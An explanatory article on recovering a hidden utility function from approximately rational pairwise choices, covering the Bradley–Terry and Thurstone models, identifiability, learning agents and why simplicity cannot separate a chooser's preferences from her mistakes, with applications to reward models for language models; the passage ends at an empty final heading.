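# Inferring an Unknown Utility from Approximately Rational Choices: What Pairwise Comparisons Can and Cannot Recover

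## Hidden utilities, pairwise choices and choice models

Psychology, economics, statistics and machine learning all study how to infer a utility function from choices. A person repeatedly chooses between two options, and an observer who sees only these choices tries to infer how much the person values each option. The person might be a taster comparing two recipes or an annotator deciding which of two chatbot answers is better.

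The hidden utility is a function that assigns each option a number for how good it is to the chooser. The data are a list of pairs, with the winner of each. A choice model links the two by giving the probability of each choice for a given utility. Without such a model, we can't infer anything about the utility from the choices, because a taster could have produced the same record by tossing a coin or by always picking the recipe she liked less.

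Pairwise choices of this kind have no known correct answers to check them against. The psychologist Louis Thurstone, who built an early theory of such comparisons in the 1920s, makes this point in *Three Psychophysical Laws*. If 80 per cent of judgments favour one handwriting sample over another, that figure measures how many judgments agree, not how many are correct.

### Three options and a formula

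Take three options, A, B and C, whose hidden utilities are 2, 1 and 0. Someone who never erred would take A over B every time, and B over C every time. People waver, though, and the usual model of the wavering is the Bradley–Terry model, which bears the names of the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry. It starts from the log odds of a choice, meaning the logarithm of the probability of choosing A divided by the probability of choosing B, and sets them equal to the difference in utility times a constant β:

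log [ P(A over B) / P(B over A) ] = β × (u(A) − u(B))

Solving for the probability gives

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(u(A) − u(B))))

With β set to 1, the odds of choosing A over B are e to the power 1, or 2.72 to 1, so the probability of choosing A is 2.72 / 3.72, or 0.73. The other pairs work the same way.

| Choice | Utility difference | Odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 1 | 2.72 to 1 | 0.73 |
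| B over C | 1 | 2.72 to 1 | 0.73 |
| A over C | 2 | 7.39 to 1 | 0.88 |

The odds multiply along the chain, so 2.72 times 2.72 gives 7.39. The model can fail a test because three pairs could in principle have any three probabilities, and it has only two free utility differences to account for them. Bradley (1982), in *Paired Comparisons*, works through 372 taste comparisons among four versions of a product. The tasters compared five of the six possible pairs and the model has three free numbers, which leaves two degrees of freedom for a chi-square test. The misfit was 2.02, about what chance alone would produce. He adds that the model usually fits data from food and consumer testing. When it does not, he often finds that one or more products have a characteristic the others lack, which may affect the comparisons involving them.

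### Working backwards from a choice

The formula runs from utility to choice. To go the other way an observer can use Bayes' rule. Write P(u) for how probable she thought a candidate utility function u was before she saw anything. After one choice of A over B, her new probability for u is

P(u | A over B) = P(A over B | u) × P(u) / P(A over B)

where the denominator adds up P(A over B | u) × P(u) across all the candidates.

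Suppose she starts with two candidates and gives each a probability of one half: the true utilities (2, 1, 0) and their reverse (0, 1, 2). She sees A chosen over B. That choice has probability 0.73 under the true utilities and 0.27 under the reverse, so her probability for the true ones rises to 0.73. Then she sees A chosen over C, which multiplies the odds by another 7.39 and takes her to 0.95. (This assumes that one choice does not influence the next.)

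She also considers a third candidate, in which the utilities are 4, 2 and 0 and β is one half. Every choice is as probable under this candidate as under the truth, because the formula depends only on the product of β and the utility difference. Her relative confidence in the two will therefore never change, however many choices she observes.

### Where the wavering comes from

Bradley and Terry's formula describes how often people's choices vary but doesn't explain why. Thurstone argued that a person's impression of the same handwriting specimen's excellence varies from one occasion to the next, and that she picks whichever specimen seems better at the time. A random utility model expresses this idea by adding a random disturbance to each option's utility and having the chooser take the option with the highest total.

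The distribution of the disturbance determines the choice model. Thurstone used the normal distribution, and in his simplest version, Case V, every option has the same amount of noise. The Gumbel or double exponential distribution, a slightly lopsided bell curve, gives Bradley–Terry exactly. Yellott (1977) proves this in *The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment*. He also proves that pairwise choices, however many, cannot single out the Gumbel distribution, because other distributions produce the same pairwise probabilities. Singling it out requires choices among three options.

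Even the normal and Gumbel versions are hard to tell apart in practice. If A beats B with probability 0.73 and B beats C with the same probability, the normal version gives A a 0.89 probability of beating C, while the Gumbel version (Bradley–Terry) gives 0.88. An experimenter would need several thousand choices to detect the difference.

The assumption of equal noise matters much more. Thurstone's *Equally Often Noticed Differences* describes three specimens, each 1.5 times as noisy as the one before. Judges prefer the second to the first 71 per cent of the time, and the third to the second equally often. The second gap in excellence is 1.5 times as large as the first, but someone who assumed equal noise would conclude that the two are the same size.

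The disturbance can represent a mistake, a passing change of taste, or a consideration that the observer failed to record, and the choice probabilities are the same in each case. *Preferences and How to Learn Them*, a set of lecture notes on how economists estimate preferences, lists treating the disturbance as a mistake and optimising what remains as one practical approach. The analyst makes that assumption without support from the choice data.

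### What the numbers mean

A utility function is ordinal if only the order of its values is meaningful, and cardinal if the sizes of the differences between them are too. If someone always picks the option with the higher utility, her pairwise choices reveal only an ordinal utility. For example, utilities of 2, 1 and 0 produce the same choices as utilities of 100, 1 and 0.

The chooser's wavering makes the gaps between utilities measurable. If A beats B about as often as B beats C, and the noise is the same throughout, then the gaps are about equal, so the utilities can't be 100, 1 and 0. Thurstone's *A Law of Comparative Judgment* explicitly takes the spread of one specimen's noise as the unit of its scale. Decision theory has an older method, which uses gambles. The chooser picks between B for certain and a coin toss between A and C. If she maximises expected utility, she is indifferent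 when the utilities are 2, 1 and 0, and takes the gamble when they are 100, 1 and 0. The two methods need not agree, because how often someone wavers between two soups may not match the risks she would take to get the better one.

All of these models leave two features of the utility scale undetermined. The first is its zero point. Adding 10 to every utility, which gives 12, 11 and 10, changes no choice probability, because only differences enter the formula. This is harmless for predicting choices, but when people compare options separately in different settings, the constant can differ between settings, so a score of 3 in one and a score of 2 in another are not comparable.

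The other open feature is scale. Multiplying every utility by ten and dividing β by ten also leaves the choice probabilities unchanged. Bierlaire, in *Note on the scale parameter*, points out that analysts usually set β to 1 because choices do not determine it, but that it still exists. As β falls towards zero, noise swamps utility and all options become equally likely. If one taster picks A over B 73 per cent of the time and another does so 95 per cent of the time, the utility gap may be three times as wide for the second taster, or she may choose with less noise. The distinction does not matter for ranking recipes, but it is crucial for adding up the two tasters' welfare or deciding which of them makes more mistakes.

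### Identifiable, and merely uncertain

Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if unlimited data of the given kind would determine it uniquely, apart from harmless changes such as adding a constant. A small sample can still give a poor estimate of an identifiable quantity, but more data will improve it. The standard error of the estimated gap between A and B is about 0.23 after 100 choices and about 0.02 after 10,000. With only three choices, there is a 39 per cent chance that all three go to A, which makes the best-fitting gap infinite, but this becomes less likely as the number of choices grows.

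More data of the same kind do not fix a failure of identification. If the observer only asks about A and B, she learns nothing about C. She needs what Bradley calls a connected set of comparisons, in which no group of options lacks a direct comparison with the rest. The Bradley–Terry model can then estimate probabilities even for pairs that nobody compared. In the taste test, nobody compared the third product with the fourth, but Bradley's estimates imply that the third would win 62 per cent of the time. That figure depends on the model, and if each pair is instead allowed its own probability, there is no estimate for that pair.

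Thurstone encountered the same problem in 1927. A judge in a generous mood may see more merit in both specimens at once, so the noise in the two assessments can be correlated. If every pair has its own correlation, each new pair adds one observed proportion and one new unknown, so the unknowns always outnumber the equations, however much judging is done. Thurstone made the problem solvable by assuming that the judge's correlation is the same for every pair. Five specimens then give ten equations for nine unknowns.

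### A short history

The mathematician Ernst Zermelo, whom Bradley credits, seems to have been the first to propose the Bradley–Terry formula, in 1929, for rating chess players. Bradley and Terry arrived at it in 1952, and one of their examples has two judges tasting roast pork from hogs on different diets. In 1959 the psychologist R. Duncan Luce derived the same formula, and its extension to larger menus, from the axiom that the odds of choosing one option over another don't depend on what else is on offer. Economists reached Luce's formula, which they call the logit model, by adding random disturbances to the theory of revealed preference, which treats choices as evidence of a consistent ordering.

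*The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley–Terry model* (2023) surveys these derivations and adds one of its own, in which Bradley–Terry is the simplest model under an explicit measure of simplicity. This convergence mostly shows that several sets of convenient assumptions lead to the same model, rather than that people choose this way.

Around 2000, computer scientists took up a more general version of the problem, called inverse reinforcement learning, in which one tries to recover a reward function from an agent's behaviour. Developers now use a closely related method as part of training language models. In *The Nature of Preferences*, Lambert gives the example of two chatbots' poems about an optimistic goldfish. Neither poem is correct, so a developer who wants better poems has to ask people which one they prefer. The developer then fits a reward model, a network that scores each answer,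 so that differences in score match the choices through the Bradley–Terry formula. Lambert reports in *On "Preferences" and Preference Data* that nearly everyone trains on comparisons reduced to "chosen" and "rejected". He doubts the foundations of this approach because the classical theorem that justifies a single utility number applies only to preferences that meet conditions such as completeness and transitivity, while annotators' preferences change over time and depend on how the question is framed.

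Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, prove that if the choice probabilities have the Bradley–Terry form, fitting the model to unlimited data recovers those probabilities for every pair that people compare. They also observe that the usual statistical guarantees assume that true scores exist.

If the chooser in the example follows Bradley–Terry, we can recover the utilities 2, 1 and 0 from her choices, up to a shift and a change of scale. But hardly anyone who studies a real person knows that her choices follow this model. They are usually willing to assume only that she is approximately rational, meaning that her picks roughly follow what she values. This is a much weaker assumption than Bradley–Terry, and people mean several different things by it, some of which do not even settle whether A is better than B.

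## What approximate rationality means, and what each meaning lets one recover

"Approximately rational" can mean that a person rarely errs, that she errs mostly when two options are close in value, that she loses little value when she errs, or that she errs less as she learns. The table lists the main versions, writing u for the hidden utility. The last column gives what an observer could work out from unlimited pairwise choices if she knew which version described the chooser.

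| Version | Condition | What unlimited choices determine |
|---|---|---|
| No errors | The better option always wins | The order |
| Constant error rate | The worse option wins a fixed share of the time, below one half, on every pair | The order and the error rate |
| Bradley–Terry errors | The log odds equal β times the utility difference | Utility differences, up to scale |
| Unknown common rule | P(A over B) = F(u(A) − u(B)), with F increasing but unknown | The order and which gaps are larger; differences up to scale if the options form a continuous range |
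| Errors of unknown shape | The better option wins more than half the time | The order |
| Small losses | The expected loss on each pair is at most ε | A limit on how much better the less chosen option can be |
| Vanishing regret | The average loss per choice tends to zero | The best option on each menu that keeps coming up, though perhaps only as a tie |

### A constant error rate

If a person chooses without error and the observer can rule out ties, one choice from each pair reveals the person's preference order. Without ruling out ties, the observer can't infer a strict preference, because a person who must name one option may pick A over B while liking both equally. Chambers, Echenique and Lambert (2021) note in *Recovering Preferences from Finite Data* that indifference among all the options is compatible with any record of choices.

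Suppose the chooser takes the worse option 10 per cent of the time on every pair, however far apart the two options are in utility. This model fits slips, such as pressing the wrong key, better than it fits hesitation. If A is better than B and B is better than C, the chooser picks the better option 90 per cent of the time in all three pairs. An observer who knows that the error rate is the same for every pair can infer the order and the error rate. She can't tell whether the utilities are 2, 1 and 0 or 100, 1 and 0, because both produce the same choice frequencies.

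If she fits the Bradley–Terry model instead, she gets an answer anyway. Say she asks about each pair equally often. A beats B exactly as often as B beats C, so the two fitted gaps have the same size, d. With β set to 1, the best-fitting d is the one that makes A's expected wins match its actual wins:

1 / (1 + e^(−d)) + 1 / (1 + e^(−2d)) = 0.9 + 0.9

The solution is d = 1.63.

| Choice | True probability | Bradley–Terry fit |
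|---|---|---|
| A over B | 0.90 | 0.84 |
| B over C | 0.90 | 0.84 |
| A over C | 0.90 | 0.96 |

The fitted utilities are 3.27, 1.63 and 0. If the true ones are 2, 1 and 0, the even spacing is right by luck. If they are 100, 1 and 0, the upper gap is 99 times the lower one, but the fit still makes them equal. Collecting more choices only makes the observer more confident in 1.63. The data contained no cardinal information, so all of it came from the model and the β she chose.

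The figure of 1.63 also depends on which pairs the observer asks about. Pukdee and colleagues prove that when the Bradley–Terry model is wrong, the fit converges to the set of Bradley–Terry probabilities closest to the chooser's true ones. Closeness means low Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much predictive accuracy one loses by using one set of probabilities when another is true. Each pair is weighted by how often it appears in the data. If the observer asks about A and B ten times as often as about either of the other pairs, the upper gap becomes 2.12 and the lower one 1.55, although the chooser hasn't changed.

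Changing the measure of closeness changes the answer again. *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* (2026) defines a Bradley–Terry score for misspecified data by applying least squares to the log odds. Here, that would make both gaps 1.46. If the choices followed Bradley–Terry, all of these methods would give the same answer.

### Which wrong error models show up in the data

Under Bradley–Terry, odds multiply along a chain, so odds of 9 to 1 for A over B and 9 to 1 for B over C imply odds of 81 to 1 for A over C. But the constant-error chooser still picks A over C with odds of 9 to 1.

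Pukdee and colleagues state that, for any number of options, choice probabilities fit Bradley–Terry exactly if and only if each option can be given a positive number h such that the odds of choosing X over Y equal h(X) / h(Y) for every pair X and Y that people compare. In the example, h would have to be 81, 9 and 1 to match the neighbouring pairs, but those values give the wrong odds for A over C. With about 55 choices on each pair, a test at the 5 per cent level would detect this mismatch four times out of five.

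Stable estimates are no substitute for this check. Pukdee and colleagues trained Bradley–Terry models on two kinds of simulated choices. One kind followed the Bradley–Terry formula. For the other, they altered the choice probabilities to violate the formula without changing the closest Bradley–Terry fit. With 131,072 comparisons, the learned scores came within about 0.1 of the same target in both cases, but the predicted choice probabilities were off by an average of 2.8 percentage points for the first kind and 6.6 for the second.

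Some violations cannot be detected. If the observer asks only about A against B and B against C, any two probabilities fit, because there is no third pair to check them against. Even with all three pairs, the check shows only that the log odds are differences on some scale, not that this scale is the hidden utility. Suppose the hidden utilities are 100, 1 and 0, but the chooser's impressions flatten out at the top, so that her log odds are 1 for A over B, 1 for B over C and 2 for A over C. These log odds add up, so the fit returns 2, 1 and 0, and no number of pairwise choices would reveal the mistake.

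Other violations, such as Thurstone's normally distributed noise, are detectable in principle but usually too small to find in practice.

### Errors that follow an unknown common rule

To see how much of the cardinal information comes from the exact Bradley–Terry formula, one can assume only that the probability of choosing A over B is F(u(A) − u(B)), where F, called the link function, is strictly increasing but unknown to the observer.

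The original probabilities of 0.73, 0.73 and 0.88 still imply that the two gaps are equal, which rules out utilities of 100, 1 and 0 without assuming the logistic curve. But the three figures of 90 per cent are inconsistent with every strictly increasing F, because the gap from A to C is larger than the gap from A to B and should produce fewer errors.

The observer learns less when the probabilities are unequal. If A beats B 80 per cent of the time and B beats C 70 per cent of the time, the Bradley–Terry model implies that the utility gap between A and B is 1.64 times the gap between B and C. If F is unknown, the ratio could be anything above 1, even if the observer also knows how often A beats C.

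More options narrow the range of utilities that fit the choices. If the options form a continuum, the observer can look for a sequence in which each option beats the next 73 per cent of the time, then measure any larger utility gap by counting steps. In the limit of ever finer steps, this recovers utility differences up to scale. It works only if the same function F relates utility differences to choice probabilities everywhere. Thurstone doubted this, arguing that differences noticed equally often need not be equal.

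Bradley–Terry's results depend mostly on the assumption that a utility gap of a given size produces the same error rate wherever it occurs, but the shape of the curve relating gaps to error rates also affects the estimates. *Semiparametric analysis for paired comparisons with covariates* (2026) uses simulations to compare the standard Bradley–Terry fit with a method that does not assume a particular noise distribution. The standard fit had the smaller bias in most cases when the noise was logistic, as Bradley–Terry requires. With non-logistic noise, its bias for one item's score exceeded 0.16, while the other method's was close to zero. The standard fit estimated the effects of the items' recorded characteristics accurately under both kinds of noise.

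Kallus (2025), in *Semiparametric Preference Optimization*, warns that a wrong link function can bias the rewards that developers infer when they train language models on people's preferences. His methods leave the link unrestricted and learn the model's behaviour directly, without identifying the reward. His guarantees concern how far that behaviour falls short of the best available.

### Errors of unknown shape

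An even weaker assumption is that the chooser picks the better option more than half the time, with no common rule linking error rates to utility gaps. Choice probabilities of 0.73 for A over B, 0.73 for B over C and 0.88 for A over C are then compatible with utilities of 100 for A, 1 for B and 0 for C. The chooser might find A and B hard to compare despite the large gap, for instance because she pays little attention to how they differ. The observer can therefore recover only the order of the utilities.

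The assumption that the better option wins every pair more often than not can still be false. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 60 per cent of the time, no utility function satisfies it.

With three options, an observer can recover the order by asking about each pair often enough. Economists usually deal with a continuum of options, such as quantities of goods, and an observer can never ask about all of them. *Recovering Preferences from Finite Data* gives an example of what can go wrong. A person always prefers more to less and chooses without error between quantities from 0 to 1. After any finite number of questions about non-zero quantities, the observer has asked nothing below some small quantity, say 0.01. A utility function that starts at 1 for a quantity of zero, falls to 0 at 0.01 and climbs back to 1 at the top fits every answer so far. If the observer keeps moving the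 dip towards zero as she asks about smaller quantities, her estimates converge to a preference in which zero is exactly as good as any other quantity.

Chambers, Echenique and Lambert prove a more drastic result in *Preference Identification* (2017), an early version of the same paper. For any continuous preference a person has over bundles of goods within given limits, there is a sequence of continuous preferences, each fitting all her choices up to that point, that converges to indifference between all bundles as the experiment grows. If the observer knew her preferences over the whole infinite list of tested options, continuity alone would determine the rest, but no finite list, however long, guarantees this.

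*Preference Identification* addresses this problem by admitting only estimates in which more is better. Suppose the person strictly prefers bundle x to bundle y. Because her preference is continuous, she also prefers a bundle slightly smaller than x to one slightly larger than y, and a thorough enough experiment will eventually include such a pair. After the observer sees that choice, any estimate in which more is better must also rank x above y. Chambers and colleagues prove that if the person's true preference is continuous and favours more, all continuous estimates of this kind that fit the data converge to it. For bundles of goods, this works even when the observer cannot tell a strict preference from a tie.

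This condition suits money and groceries but helps less with recipes, because there is no agreed sense in which one recipe is "more" than another. Chambers and colleagues themselves give the example of lotteries over a few dissimilar objects, as in school choice, where the condition would require everyone to rank the objects the same way.

The later version of the paper replaces "more is better" with conditions that cover other settings:

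- Whenever x is at least as good as y, there are options close to x and y for which the preference is strict. This rules out whole regions of indifference.
- The set of preferences that the observer considers possible is closed, meaning that if a sequence of them converges, the limit is also in the set. The example with the dip violates this, since its limit contains a region of indifference.
- The options in the experiment come arbitrarily close to every option there is, and the person eventually chooses between every two of them.

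The space of options must also meet some technical conditions, which ordinary spaces of goods and lotteries satisfy. The theorem does not require preferences to be transitive, so the preferences the observer recovers may contain cycles that no utility function can represent.

### Recovering a preference from noisy choices

*Recovering Preferences from Finite Data* also covers people who make mistakes. The observer draws pairs at random in a way that gives every region of the option space some chance of appearing and ties probability zero. The person must pick the better option with probability greater than one half. Apart from that and a technical condition, her errors can depend on the pair in almost any way.

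The observer then chooses, from the preferences she considers possible, the one that contradicts the fewest choices. With options A, B and C and a constant error rate of 10 per cent, the correct order contradicts 10 per cent of the choices, and swapping A with B raises that to 37 per cent. These figures are the same for utilities of 2, 1 and 0 as for 100, 1 and 0. Chambers and colleagues prove that under their conditions the estimate converges in probability to the true preference. The observer doesn't need to show anyone the same pair twice. When the options form a continuum, she can learn about one pair from choices between similar pairs.

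The number of choices this takes depends on r, the smallest amount by which the agreement rate falls when one replaces the true preference with one that is wrong by a given margin. If the set of possible preferences is not too rich (technically, if it has finite Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension), the number of choices that guarantees an estimate within that margin grows in proportion to 1/r². Suppose two people have the same preferences, but one errs 10 per cent of the time on every pair and the other errs 45 per cent of the time. The first person chooses the option they prefer 90 per cent of the time and the other option 10 per cent of the time, a difference of 80 points. For the second person the difference is 10 points, so r is eight times smaller and the guarantee requires 64 times as many choices.

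A very weak form of approximate rationality can therefore be enough to recover the order of a person's preferences. But the observer must know that error rates stay below one half, and the choices themselves cannot confirm this. A person who picks the worse of two recipes 60 per cent of the time looks exactly like someone with the opposite preference who picks the better one 60 per cent of the time.

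### From the preference to the utility

*Recovering utility* (Chambers, Echenique and Lambert, 2023) shows that a better estimate of a person's preference does not always give an observer a better estimate of the person's utility function. The utility estimate can fail to improve even when the observer has the preference exactly right from the start.

With A, B and C, their example divides the utilities 2, 1 and 0 by a number k, then adds a constant chosen so that the squares of the three results sum to 1. The table shows what happens as k grows.

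| k | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.672 | 0.572 | 0.472 |
| 100 | 0.587 | 0.577 | 0.567 |
| Limit | 0.577 | 0.577 | 0.577 |

Every row before the limit represents the same preferences over both gambles and sure options, but the limit represents indifference among all three options. An observer could therefore report a correct utility function at every stage and still converge to an incorrect one.

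*Preference Identification* shows that when more is better, for any given representation of the true preference, some sequence of utility functions converges to it. The observer has to choose that sequence carefully, because the utility functions her method happens to produce may not converge to that representation.

One way to choose a utility function is to adopt a convention for turning preferences into numbers. For noisy choices between bundles of goods, *Recovering utility* uses the Wald representation, which finds an equally attractive bundle containing the same quantity of every good and uses that quantity as the utility. If someone is indifferent between four apples with one pear and two apples with two pears, the first bundle has a utility of 2. Chambers and colleagues prove that the utility function that explains the most choices converges to the correct Wald representation if either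 utilities don't change too abruptly from one bundle to the next or scaling two bundles by the same factor never reverses the preference between them. Under the first condition, with two goods, the error bound shrinks with the fourth root of the number of choices, so halving it takes sixteen times as many.

They also require the chance of picking the better bundle to exceed one half by some minimum margin on every pair. A Bradley–Terry chooser fails this requirement when bundles vary continuously, because her chance of picking the better bundle approaches one half as the two bundles get closer in value.

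The resulting numbers rank bundles but don't measure how strongly anyone prefers one to another, even though they look cardinal. A bundle with a Wald utility of 4 is as good as four of everything, but it isn't necessarily twice as good as a bundle with a utility of 2, since squaring every number would leave the order unchanged. Measuring strength of preference requires a further assumption about errors or a different kind of evidence, such as response times or choices between lotteries.

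### Cheap mistakes

A person might also count as approximately rational if she loses little utility through her mistakes. On this definition, her expected loss on any pair (her chance of choosing the worse option times the utility gap) is at most some small ε.

Suppose ε is 0.27 and the chooser always picks A over B. B could still be better by up to 0.27, since she would then lose no more than ε by always picking A. If she picks A 73 per cent of the time, B could be better by up to 0.37. In both cases, the observer learns that B isn't much better than A, but not which of them is better.

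Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, reach a much stronger assumption from a similar starting point. They model an approximately rational person as following the Boltzmann rule, which for two options is Bradley–Terry, and treat β as a measure of how rational she is. They derive the rule from satisficing, or settling for an option that is good enough. Of all the ways of choosing whose expected reward is within ε of the best, the Boltzmann rule has the highest entropy, which roughly means that it adds the least further structure. A larger ε gives a smaller β. As β goes to infinity, choices become error-free, and each one gives only an inequality between rewards.

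This derivation supports the Boltzmann form on a single menu. To recover utility differences, the observer also needs β to be the same on every menu, and a fixed ε does not guarantee that. With β at 1, the chooser loses 0.27 on average when choosing between A and B, and 0.24 between A and C. Keeping her average loss at 0.27 would require a β of 0.93 for A against C, and 0.06 for two options with utilities of 100 and 1.

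With only two options, the formula can give the better one any probability between one half and one, depending on β. An observer who lets β vary freely from pair to pair can therefore recover only the order of the options, just as when the shape of the errors is unknown.

### Choosers who are still learning

All of these definitions describe a person whose way of choosing stays the same. But someone new to a film service may try several genres before she learns that she likes thrillers best, and her early choices will be poor evidence of what she likes. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, ask what an observer can infer from such a person's choices alone. She sees the reward of each option she tries, but the observer does not.

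They consider two kinds of learner. A no-regret learner's average regret tends to zero. Her regret after T choices is the total reward she would have got by picking the best option every time, minus the total she got. Suppose options A, B and C have utilities 2, 1 and 0, and she picks C once, B once and then A forever. Her regret is 2 + 1 = 3, so her average regret is 3/T, which tends to zero as T grows.

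The observer learns from her choices that A is at least as good as anything else, and in general nothing more. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove this with a learner who picks A every time. Her behaviour is optimal if the rewards for A, B and C are 1, 0 and 0, but also if all three are one third, or for any other rewards where no option beats A. The observer therefore can't tell whether A is better than B or equal to it, and has no evidence about how B compares with C.

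No method of prediction can avoid this. The reward lists (1, 0, 0) and (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) are 0.82 apart in Euclidean distance, so no guess can be close to both. For at least one of them, the observer's error averages at least 0.41 per round, however long she watches.

Predicting the best option is easy by comparison. Each time, the observer can guess that the learner's previous pick has a reward of 1 and every other option has a reward of 0. If she acted on these guesses, and rewards lie between 0 and 1, her total regret would exceed the limit on the learner's regret by at most 1. When the learner faces several situations, or states, the observer can do the same within each state, and the extra regret is at most the number of states.

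The result carries over to pairwise choices if one treats each pair as a separate state. Suppose that A against B, B against C and A against C each make up a steady share of a person's choices. If her average regret vanishes, she must end up picking the better option of each pair almost every time, so the observer can recover the order as if from an error-free chooser. But vanishing regret does not rule out mistakes on a pair that comes up more and more rarely, because they add too little to the average.

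The other kind is a Boltzmann learner, who picks options at random with Boltzmann probabilities based on her current estimates of their rewards. Her estimates converge to the true rewards, but she goes on wavering at a fixed β. For this learner the observer can recover the rewards themselves, if she knows β and fixes the zero point. She counts how often the learner has picked each option and takes logarithms:

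estimated reward of A = (1/β) × (log share of A − average log share) + constant

Suppose options A, B and C have rewards of 2, 1 and 0, and β is 1. When offered all three, a learner who already knows the rewards picks A 67 per cent of the time, B 24 per cent and C 9 per cent. The formula then returns a gap of exactly 1 between A and B, and between B and C. Suppose instead that she believes all three are equally good for her first 100 choices, and then learns the rewards. After 1,000 choices, the observer's estimated gaps are about 0.91 and 0.80. After 10,000, they are 0.99 and 0.98, because the early choices make up a smaller share of the record.

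Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that, in general, the observer's average error goes to zero when the learner's does. The guarantee applies only after the learner has tried every option, and it is weaker when she picks some options very rarely. They offer only conjectures about whether the observer could also match the learner's choice probabilities closely enough for the corresponding guarantee.

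A no-regret learner may stop mistakenly picking B and C altogether, after which her choices carry no further information about them. But a Boltzmann learner keeps making these mistakes forever, at rates that depend on the value of B and C. Abdel Sadek and colleagues doubt that this is a good model of people with limited abilities, because a person would have to estimate every reward perfectly to err at exactly the Boltzmann rates.

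## Why choices alone do not separate utility from mistakes

In every case so far, the observer knew something about how the chooser's picks depend on her utility, for example that she errs at a constant rate or picks the better option more than half the time. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that without such knowledge the observer cannot work out from the choices both what the chooser wants and how she goes wrong, and that preferring simple explanations does not help.

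### Planners and rewards

Armstrong and Mindermann split a person's behaviour into two parts. A reward function gives a number to each action in each situation. A planner is a complete description of how the person turns a reward function into behaviour, mistakes included. Applying the planner p to the reward function R produces a policy π, which lists what she does in every situation:

p(R) = π

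In this setup, the observer already knows the agent's whole policy, so she would learn nothing from watching more choices. She has to find the agent's planner p and reward R. A planner–reward pair (p, R) is compatible with the policy if p, applied to R, produces that policy.

Let A, B and C again be recipes with hidden utilities 2, 1 and 0. A taster always picks A over B and A over C. Offered B and C, she always picks C, because the menu describes it more attractively. That choice is a mistake by her own lights. All of these pairs produce her behaviour:

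| Pair | Reward | Planner |
|---|---|---|
| Intended | 2 for A, 1 for B, 0 for C | Picks the better recipe, except that the menu's wording makes her take C over B |
| Perfect maximiser | 1 for whatever she in fact picks from each menu, 0 for the alternative | Picks the highest reward |
| Fixed habit | 0 for everything | Picks A over B, A over C and C over B, whatever the rewards |
| Minimiser | −1 for whatever she in fact picks from each menu, 0 for the alternative | Picks the lowest reward |
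| Intended, reversed | −2 for A, −1 for B, 0 for C | Flips the sign of every reward, then does what the intended planner does |

Armstrong and Mindermann call the maximiser, the habit and the minimiser degenerate, because each is a trivial rewriting of the policy. A planner like the habit, which ignores the reward, produces the same behaviour with any reward function. This proves that for every policy and every reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function. An observer who knows nothing about the planner therefore cannot rule out that B is the taster's favourite recipe.

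This is worse than not knowing the zero point or scale of a utility function, because the ranking doesn't depend on either. Suppose a helper has to pick A or B for the taster, and rewards lie between −1 and 1. If he picks A, she may get −1 where B would have given her 1, a loss of 2. Tossing a coin reduces the worst expected loss to 1, which is the best he can do. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a general theorem that for any policy the helper follows, some reward function makes him lose at least half as much as the worst possible policy could.

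The same constructions work when the chooser is inconsistent. A taster who picks recipe A over recipe B 73 per cent of the time may prefer A and sometimes make mistakes, or prefer B and usually make mistakes. She may be indifferent and pick A 73 per cent of the time out of habit. Or she may get a reward for whichever recipe she picks on each occasion, so she never makes a mistake.

### Why simplicity does not select the intended pair

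Any set of data fits many theories, and scientists usually deal with this by preferring the simpler ones. An observer might hope that "she likes A best and menus sway her" is simpler than the degenerate alternatives. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a pair by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of it. Their argument has three steps:

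1. Running the planner on the reward gives the policy. This takes only a short extra instruction, so a program for any compatible pair is nearly a program for the policy.
2. Another short instruction turns the policy into a degenerate pair. For the habit, it is "ignore the reward and follow this policy". For the maximiser, it is "give a reward of 1 for following this policy, and pick the highest reward". The minimiser needs the same instruction with the signs flipped.
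3. So each degenerate pair is at most slightly more complex than any compatible pair, including the simplest one.

If the shortest program for the intended pair is 10,000 bits long and the extra instructions take 50 bits, the fixed habit needs at most 10,050 bits. The reversed version of the intended pair needs only some extra minus signs, so a preference for simplicity can't reliably distinguish a utility function from its opposite.

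The result depends on the programming language, since someone could invent a language in which the intended pair is written as "0" and every other pair takes pages. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore restrict their proof to languages in which the extra instructions are short. This seems fair, because picking the highest reward takes a few lines in any ordinary language.

A more serious worry is that "slightly more complex" can still matter a lot. Simplicity priors usually halve a theory's probability for each extra bit, so a difference of 10 bits means odds of 1,024 to 1. Perhaps the shortest description of the taster's behaviour consists of a goal and a way of pursuing it. A program for the fixed habit would then have to contain that description plus some extra code, and the intended pair would be shorter by the length of that code. The three steps don't rule this out. But the reversed pair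 would still be a problem, because one can write it directly, with "lowest" in place of "highest" and the opposite sign on each reward, and the two programs may then be equally long.

Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the intended pair is much more complex than the degenerate ones, so a preference for simplicity would lead to the wrong answer. One of their reasons is that human biases are very detailed. In anchoring experiments, people who had just thought about the last digits of their social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of someone's planner has to include the sizes of such effects.

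By itself this proves little, because the figures are already part of her policy and every compatible pair has to reproduce them. The argument depends on how much extra information it takes to say which parts of the behaviour are mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann's evidence is that people disagree about which parts are. American and Indian subjects explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. In a study of the Allais paradox, a puzzle about choices between gambles, people disagreed about which answer was rational, and some changed their minds after the experimenters argued with them. Any division into wants and mistakes therefore reflects somebody's judgement, and a description of the division has to include that judgement, though nobody has measured how many bits this takes.

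Other measures of simplicity do not single out the intended pair. Penalising slow programs seems to count against the maximiser, which has to work out what the taster would do once for every option it considers, but not against the fixed habit, which runs as fast as the policy itself. Limiting the complexity of the reward alone favours the habit, whose reward is zero everywhere, and limiting the complexity of the planner alone favours the maximiser and the minimiser. Requiring the planner and reward to be about equally complex excludes all three, but it does not exclude a combination that uses the habit for half of the menus and the maximiser for the rest.

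### Why predicting a person does not show how to improve on her choices

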